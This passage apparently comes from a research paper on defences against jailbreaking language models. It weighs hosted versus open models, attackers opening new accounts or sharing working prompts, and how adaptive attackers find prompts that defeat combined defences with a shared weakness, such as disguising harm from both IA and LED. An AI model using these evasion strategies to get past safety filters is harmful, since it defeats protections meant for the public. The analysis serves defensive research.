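This favours defences on hosted services, where the operator can monitor accounts. If a developer releases a model edited with LED, an attacker can run it privately, so $q$ is zero. The same applies to IA on an open model, where the attacker can also leave out the IA prompt. Even on a hosted service, attackers can open new accounts or practise on a similar open model first. They can also share a prompt that works, so only the first of them needs the extra effort. Delaying attackers helps least when one harmful answer is enough, as with instructions that someone can save and pass on. It helps more when the attacker needs a steady supply, as with personalised scam messages.

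Combining defences can make a model safer because a prompt must get past all of them. Luo and Han tested combinations drawn from 15 defences and concluded that well-chosen combinations provide substantial safety with little loss of answer quality. They covered input filters, changes to the prompt and output filters, but not changes to the weights such as LED. Their attackers could see only the model's replies, used a single message at a time and had at most 80 tries per request. These limits reasonably describe an ordinary misuser, but not the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues, who still got past several filters used together.

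Two defences that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent. An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that defeat both, and will find them more easily if the defences share a weakness. IA and LED both depend on the model's own ability to recognise a harmful request, so a prompt that disguises the harm well enough may defeat both. An output filter that reads only the answer would probably complement either defence better than the other would, since it does not have to interpret the disguised prompt.
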